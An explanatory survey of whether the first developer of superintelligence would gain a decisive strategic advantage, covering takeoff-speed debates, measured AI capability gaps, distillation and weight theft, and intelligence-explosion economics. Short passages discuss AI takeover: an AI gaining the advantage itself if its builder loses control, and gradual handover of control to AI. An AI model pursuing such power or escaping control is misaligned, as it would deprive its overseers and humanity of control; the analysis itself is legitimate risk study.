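# Whether the first builder of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and what would follow for the economy and society

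## What a decisive advantage means and what the claim assumes

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain such an advantage. Some AI researchers and policy writers believe it would, so they think it matters enormously which company or country gets there first. Others expect several developers to get there at about the same time, or expect very capable AI to make its owners rich but not give them control of the world.

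### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work that people can do. Many writers use the term for cognitive work only, which sets a lower bar, because a system could write software and keep a company's books without being able to repair a roof. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every domain of thought. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a survey of expert opinion, uses the word both for AI that surpasses the brightest individuals and for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. World domination follows more easily from the second meaning, since a state already pools the knowledge of many thousands of clever people.

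The number of copies of an AI that its owner can run depends on compute, the hardware and computing time that developers use to train and run AI. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that only keeps the peace and that people hardly notice from day to day. Any singleton could solve problems of global coordination, such as halting an arms race. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. The great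 danger he saw was that a bad singleton would escape the outside pressures on a badly run state, which loses ground to its neighbours, loses people to emigration and is exposed to foreign ideas.

### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*). The level required changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not conquer it today. Domination may also take far more than the power to destroy. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, therefore added a lower category, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society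 at risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. This category would include an AI that could destroy civilisation only by destroying itself too.

Bostrom also distinguished having an advantage from deciding to use it. The usual example is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower said of such a war that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

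People disagree about whether the atomic monopoly ever gave the United States a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the Americans could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished their small stock of bombs while the Soviets were in disarray, and gone on to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The monopoly may have been a decisive advantage that the United States chose not to use, or it may have been a large advantage but not a decisive one.

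Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain people would not apply to artificial systems. For example, people rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even. This argument applies only when the AI itself decides. If officials or company directors give the orders, their caution and scruples still matter.

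Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale includes willingness in the definition. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues developing. A germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity could give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. An enforceable treaty that created one joint AI laboratory, with strong punishments for defectors, could without a war give the advantage to the countries leading it. Pimpale's version is easier to apply to a particular weapon or plan, but Bostrom's is safer for judging risk because a new leader can change a country's will overnight without changing its capabilities.

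### Origins of the idea

The idea began as an argument about machines and people, not a race between builders. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, set it out in a paper written in 1965 (Good, 1966). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s and held that nobody could foresee what lay beyond that point.

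The political side of the idea comes from Bostrom, who was already using the word "singleton" on a mailing list in November 1998 and explained there that a singleton could contain many independent minds (Bostrom, 1998). In his 2005 paper, he argued that an agency that gained a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. A singleton would be a plausible result, and surveillance and other security technologies might then make it permanent.

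In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how such a breakthrough would arrive, in blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to pull far ahead of all others within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, various people invent and improve technologies over decades or longer, and each invention makes others possible, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway.

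The two men disagreed about how fast progress would be and where it would happen, and location matters at least as much as speed for world domination. Very fast progress gives nobody the upper hand if every developer shares in it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson. He doubted that superintelligence would come at all, but thought that if it did, it would come gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for the first mover.

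In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether the front-runner gains a decisive advantage depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, and the front-runner would probably gain a decisive advantage. If it takes many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months to a few years, either outcome is possible.

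In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano, a co-creator of the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, agreed that a very rapid jump would give a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without one. Katja Grace noted that until an AI contributes most of its own improvement, that improvement comes mainly from the rest of the world, which must then be advancing at a similar pace. Later technology has also made a very rapid jump look less likely. According to Pimpale, some of Bostrom's contemporaries had in mind explicitly programmed AI that needed no lengthy training and so might improve within hours. Pimpale expects today's language models to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, which is long enough for several projects to advance at once.

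### The belief in current policy

Pimpale attributes much of the idea's current influence to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that forecast a race between the United States and China for control of AGI and was read in the technology industry and in government. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 described a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. PBS News' *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* reported that he did so because he worried the order could weaken America's lead.

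Trump put the belief most plainly on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown the day before so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News ran as *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He repeated the line in capitals on social media the next day. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reproduces the post.

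Trump did not explain how the winner would win, and his words fit ordinary commercial and military leadership as well as they fit world domination. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes another reason for regulating AI lightly, his reluctance to impede hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Still, he chose to protect the US lead over slowing AI development.

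### Five conditions

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first builder of superintelligence will overpower everyone else. This belief depends on a chain of five conditions.

1. Someone has a lead. The clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present ability. The capability gap is how much more able the leader's systems are at one moment. Suppose that ability, on some scale, doubles every six months: a follower six months behind then always has half the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to one month for both, the same six months amount to a factor of 64.

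2. The lead lasts or grows until its holder can use it. Leads shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, copying, theft, hiring or independent discovery. Adherents of the doctrine expect AI that does AI research to outrun diffusion, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

3. The leader can convert better AI into force or wealth. New weapons take energy, materials and physical experiments as well as ideas, and an army has to fit them into what it already has. The starting size of the project matters as well. One member of the reading group argued that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world, since outmatching its armies might be enough. Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still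 be smaller than the world's militaries.

4. Rivals do not stop the leader first. They could sabotage its data centres, attack them outright or threaten nuclear retaliation.

5. The builder controls the system. Amadori and colleagues place the main split between the dominance doctrine and what they call the "extinction doctrine" here. Both camps expect AI of enormous power, and the second expects humanity to lose control of it.

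The strong claim is true only if all five conditions hold, so its probability is the product of each condition's probability given the ones before it. If each of those probabilities were 80 per cent, the claim would have a probability of about 33 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the conditions affect one another. For example, an intelligence explosion that finished within a week would widen the lead and leave rivals no time to react, but it would also leave the builder very little time to check that the system was under control.

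The claim that the first builder will dominate fails if any link breaks, but the outcome depends on which one. If the technology spread fast, several powers would have comparable AI. If AI could not produce overwhelming force or wealth, it might take over much human work while states, armies and markets carried on roughly as before. If the builder failed to control the AI, the AI itself could gain the decisive advantage its builder had hoped for.

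Dominance might also come more slowly, through the economy. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes a gradual path alongside three faster ones. On this path, AIs make up a growing part of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to develop more of them and give them more control. In Sotala's 2018 account, companies and governments hand over one function after another because it benefits them, until they depend on systems they know to be risky. This could happen without any single builder having come first. A leading country might benefit from a similar process if its earnings from AI bought more compute, and so more AI, faster than any follower could match. The research organisation RAND calls the point at which the follower can no longer catch up a decisive economic advantage. Refuting the idea of a takeover within a week therefore does not rule out every route to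 dominance. But the slow route does give rivals and voters years to notice what is happening and to copy the leader or resist.

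## How large the leads are today and how they close

The leading American AI companies are weeks to a few months apart. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are roughly four to seven months behind those companies' best models, and most are Chinese. Estimates of China's lag range from under two months to almost a year, largely because researchers use different tests and define the lag differently.

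### How researchers measure a lead

Researchers measure a lead in months by finding when the leader's models first scored as well as the follower's best model does now. They need a single scale because a test that suits weak models is too easy for strong ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. The method treats each AI model as a student and each test task as an exam question. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version of the method, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

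On Epoch's index, the top companies were almost level in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, and the margins of error overlapped. The companies released all four models within nine weeks. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 scored three points higher than Google's and Anthropic's models, which tied. But AI Central's *A week of new models* notes that Gemini beat GPT-5.5 on three of that index's ten tests.

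Open-weight models were further back. In the first months of 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch had measured a gap of three months in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Epoch also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

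*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight, partly because a model with strong hacking skills may still stall there if it struggles with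 long tasks.

These lags matter more when progress is fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a developer with a lead of four to seven months would have models that can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rivals' models can.

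The measured gap between Chinese and American models can vary several-fold with the choice of tests. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, V4 was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance and included unpublished ones, found a lag of eight months. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suggested that Chinese labs, perhaps unwittingly, "teach to the test". One exception is GLM-5.2, which beat GPT-5.5 on a new office-work exam it could not have trained for. Still, developers cannot easily train for questions they have never seen, so the larger gaps on private tests deserve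 more weight.

### Why Stanford called the gap closed

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives the underlying figure, a lead of just 2.7 per cent for Anthropic's best model in March 2026. CAISI published its eight-month estimate that May.

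The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Stanford's 2.7 per cent is a gap in ratings, which analysts calculate from people's choices between two models' answers. The ratings work like those in chess. The top models had about 1,500 points, so a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and people prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* describes the two countries' best models as nearly indistinguishable in such a comparison. Both models can handle most everyday questions easily, so the votes can be close even when one model is much better at difficult work.

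A percentage of a rating also has little meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. On CAISI's scale, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

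*China narrowing AI gap with US*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese state's English-language newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a figure measures the capability gap on one scale, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the leader's scores have been rising.

### What public scores leave out

Most published figures give the backward gap, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. This equals the clock-time lead only if the follower keeps retracing the leader's path at the same speed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The backward gap on Epoch's index was 4.4 to 5.3 months. To estimate the clock-time lead, scaling01 projected when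 Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of that spring. The trend for Chinese models as a whole would reach it 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, and Moonshot's own steeper trend would reach it in 8.6 months. On Artificial Analysis's index the backward gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but that index gives more than half its weight to agent work and short coding problems.

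All these figures are based on public release dates. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Such delays distort the comparison unless the follower holds its models back for as long, and scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American labs could add another month to their real lead. In July he suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while Kimi K3 appeared to catch up. Kimi K3's later ranking fits that suspicion. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released newer models.

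Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. If two countries had equally able models but one had ten times the computing hardware, that country would still have a large advantage.

### Whether the gap is widening

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag could grow to nine months. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open models were three to six months behind. The US government had since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

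The nine-month figure is a forecast, and the evidence for a wider gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. On hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That looks like a longer lag than the four to seven months AISI found, but Barry used Epoch's hacking index and AISI used its own tasks.

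*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one lab jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. In each era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. If this pattern continues, a wider gap in late 2026 may be the start of another cycle. But three eras are a small sample, and a lab that knows exactly what its rival did still needs the chips to repeat it.

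### The channels through which leads close

Published research is the easiest way for a follower to learn. Chinese institutions can absorb a great deal of it. They wrote 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024, against 7.6 per cent for American institutions, according to Business Today, which cites the Stanford index. Secrecy slows this kind of learning. Epoch's table includes estimates of the computation used to train several Chinese open models, but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. But when even a secretive company sells a product, its rivals learn that a certain ability is achievable and can study how the product behaves.

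Publishing a model's weights gives others the finished model. AISI points out that the developer cannot then recall the copies, and that users can strip out the safeguards. Anyone with enough hardware is therefore no further behind the leader than the best open model is. Running such a model can take a lot of hardware, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers can also delay publishing the weights or refuse to. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 to finish security checks. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety for such a delay. Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed.

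Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" ways. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation, and nobody outside the labs knows how much it contributed. scaling01 found that from about autumn 2025, leading Chinese labs improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at well-known tests, or the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead.

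American companies have tried to stop rivals from distilling their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies began sharing information to detect distillation. They also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for copying a model, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with these obstacles. The surest defence is to keep a model unreleased so that rivals cannot query it.

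Theft of the weights would wipe out a lead overnight if the thief had the hardware to run the model. There is little evidence on how likely this is. According to AI Central, a small group of outsiders used a contractor's login to access Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. They gained only the use of the model, which is much less than a copy of it, but they did so without a state's resources. *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*, a Greek news report from To Thema Online, mentions a Financial Times investigation into gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection against state spying.

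Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change employers. Cloutier and colleagues recall the "Mistral exodus" of 2023, when researchers left Meta's AI laboratory and some of them helped to found Mistral, a French competitor. SAN, citing Stanford, reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, while China tries to bring its own researchers home. A returning researcher knows which ideas worked and which failed, and so can save a new employer many experiments. But nobody has measured how many months of a lead researchers take with them, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly because the field changes every few months.

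Labs that start from the same literature and have similar hardware may arrive at the same result independently, without any leak. Security cannot prevent this, though a shortage of compute can. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese labs lack the computing power to train the strongest models, so they try to catch up by refining models after the main training run. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The shortage is not absolute, though, since DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips.

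### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The company had already privately warned senior US officials that the model made large cyberattacks more likely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a draft Anthropic post that called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that it was more capable than earlier models, especially in attacks that require many steps. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for Epoch, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and judged the model about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

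Anthropic was seven months ahead of the trend, but on AISI's simulated attacks its lead over its closest competitor lasted less than a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. On 4 May, *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that a restricted version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed one of the attacks from beginning to end, which only one system had done before. The lead over OpenAI was shorter because the trend reflected only what the industry had already achieved, and OpenAI was about to make a similar jump.

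Chinese developers took longer. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78 per cent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour trial it completed 130 attack-development tasks, against 247 for Mythos 5. So more than four months after the Mythos Preview announcement, the best open model had caught up at finding flaws, where Anthropic's advance was doubtful, but not at exploiting them, where it was clear. Anthropic had expected other companies to build models of this class within six to twelve months, according to Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera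 Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic used the interval mainly for defence and research. It gave the model to 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, some more than ten years old. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (late July 2026) describes using Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to attack a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. In June the company also released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to general customers.

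An owner that wanted to attack could have used the same weeks to do so, but it would have had little time before OpenAI had comparable tools, and the organisations in Anthropic's programme were repairing their software throughout.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both told the US government first.

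The announcement is good evidence that at least two labs now have models that can make new discoveries in a field where experts had searched for weaknesses for decades. Neither lab needed the other's help, so neither could have kept this ability to itself by guarding its secrets. The announcement also confirms that public models are a poor guide to what the leading labs can do.

The companies date their discoveries only to "recent months" and are withholding the exact timelines, so one may have been a week or several months ahead of the other. They have not named the algorithms either, so they may have found different weaknesses, in which case neither had matched the other's result. The two efforts were also not wholly independent, because both companies routinely test their models on cryptography and could draw on the same published mathematics. Anthropic's paper in July had already shown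 publicly that the approach could work.

Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", which suggests that they do not count on staying ahead for long. The warning is not evidence that a Chinese lab or anyone else has found the same weaknesses, but anyone who had found them and wanted to read other people's messages would have good reason to keep quiet.

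## Whether a head start grows when AI does the research

A lead of a few weeks or months gives a developer little time to do anything decisive. The lead could matter far more if AI took over the research that improves AI, because the leader might then make years of progress while its rivals made very little. For that to happen, progress has to speed up a great deal, and the leader has to benefit from the speed-up well before anyone else does.

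### The feedback loop

AI companies improve their models by using more compute and by improving software, meaning algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model. Better software lets the same chips do more work. If that work is AI research, the extra research improves the software further, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle can still slow down, because each improvement takes more effort than the last. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips do twice as much research. If the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, it takes just as long. If it takes less than twice as much research, it arrives sooner, and the doubling after that arrives even sooner.

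In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI does the research, progress keeps accelerating only if software doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate how r affects timing. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The number p is 1 if every extra researcher contributes fully, and smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work or run short of compute. With p at 1 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. With r at 0.8, each takes 19 per cent more, so progress slows. If p is only 0.3, an r of 1.2 shortens each doubling by just 3 per cent, so progress can accelerate slowly even when r is above 1.

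Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress at a company after it started using AI that could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, thinking at 30 times human speed. They kept the company's compute fixed and put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They found about a 60 per cent chance that the company would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

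Much of this gain comes from an initial jump, in which Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress becomes between two and 32 times as fast. Software could therefore still advance a great deal within a year if r were slightly below 1. The simulated explosion ends as software approaches the limit of what any program could do with the same chips. They guess that this limit is six to 16 factors of ten away. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

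Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that fully automating research might not bring the explosion that Good predicted, because the returns to research could be too low to keep progress accelerating.

### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Researchers have to test their ideas about AI, usually by training a model. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of them might be waiting for results.

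The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and wheels, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute. Well above 1, labour can largely replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI research using two models. In their main model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was about zero.

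A company short of compute could use better software to run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. Its AI researchers could also stop failing experiments early and try ideas on small models first. But small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main training run have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which suggests that some gains appear only at scales that take a lot of compute to test.

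Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r to allow for scarce compute, but they assume an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1, at which extra labour always helps. If the two counted equally, a hundredfold increase in AI labour with the same compute would yield ten times as much research. With an elasticity near zero, the same increase would add almost no research.

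Existing data cannot settle whether a head start grows when AI does the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and see how much each team achieves. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

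### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability as a researcher, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, meaning the amount of research it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that people still have to do limit research output. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, or about 370-fold if it could do nine-tenths of them. If only capability rises, a company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

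An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a shortage of compute would make an explosion less likely than in these simulations.

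Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to speed up research for AI progress to become self-sustaining. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which implies that doubling effort doubles efficiency (r is about 1). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 per cent a point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50 per cent, which is too little to sustain acceleration. But they also see evidence that the figure has been rising.

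A different estimate of how fast algorithms improve could reverse this result. The cited estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold, to tenfold. At tenfold, r would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the present 9. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

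Acceleration might also stay confined to work that a computer can easily check, such as making algorithms run faster. Some of that work will run out, because AI can at most double the speed of code that already runs at half its maximum. And a model that is superb at optimising code may not be much better at running a factory or planning a campaign, so the leader could pull far ahead in AI research but only a little ahead in everything else.

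### How much of the research AI does today

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's own AI agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of assignments to launch them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

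Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

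OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. So researchers already value the agents highly, even compared with scarce chips. But their answers cannot show what a thousand times as much AI labour would be worth with the same chips.

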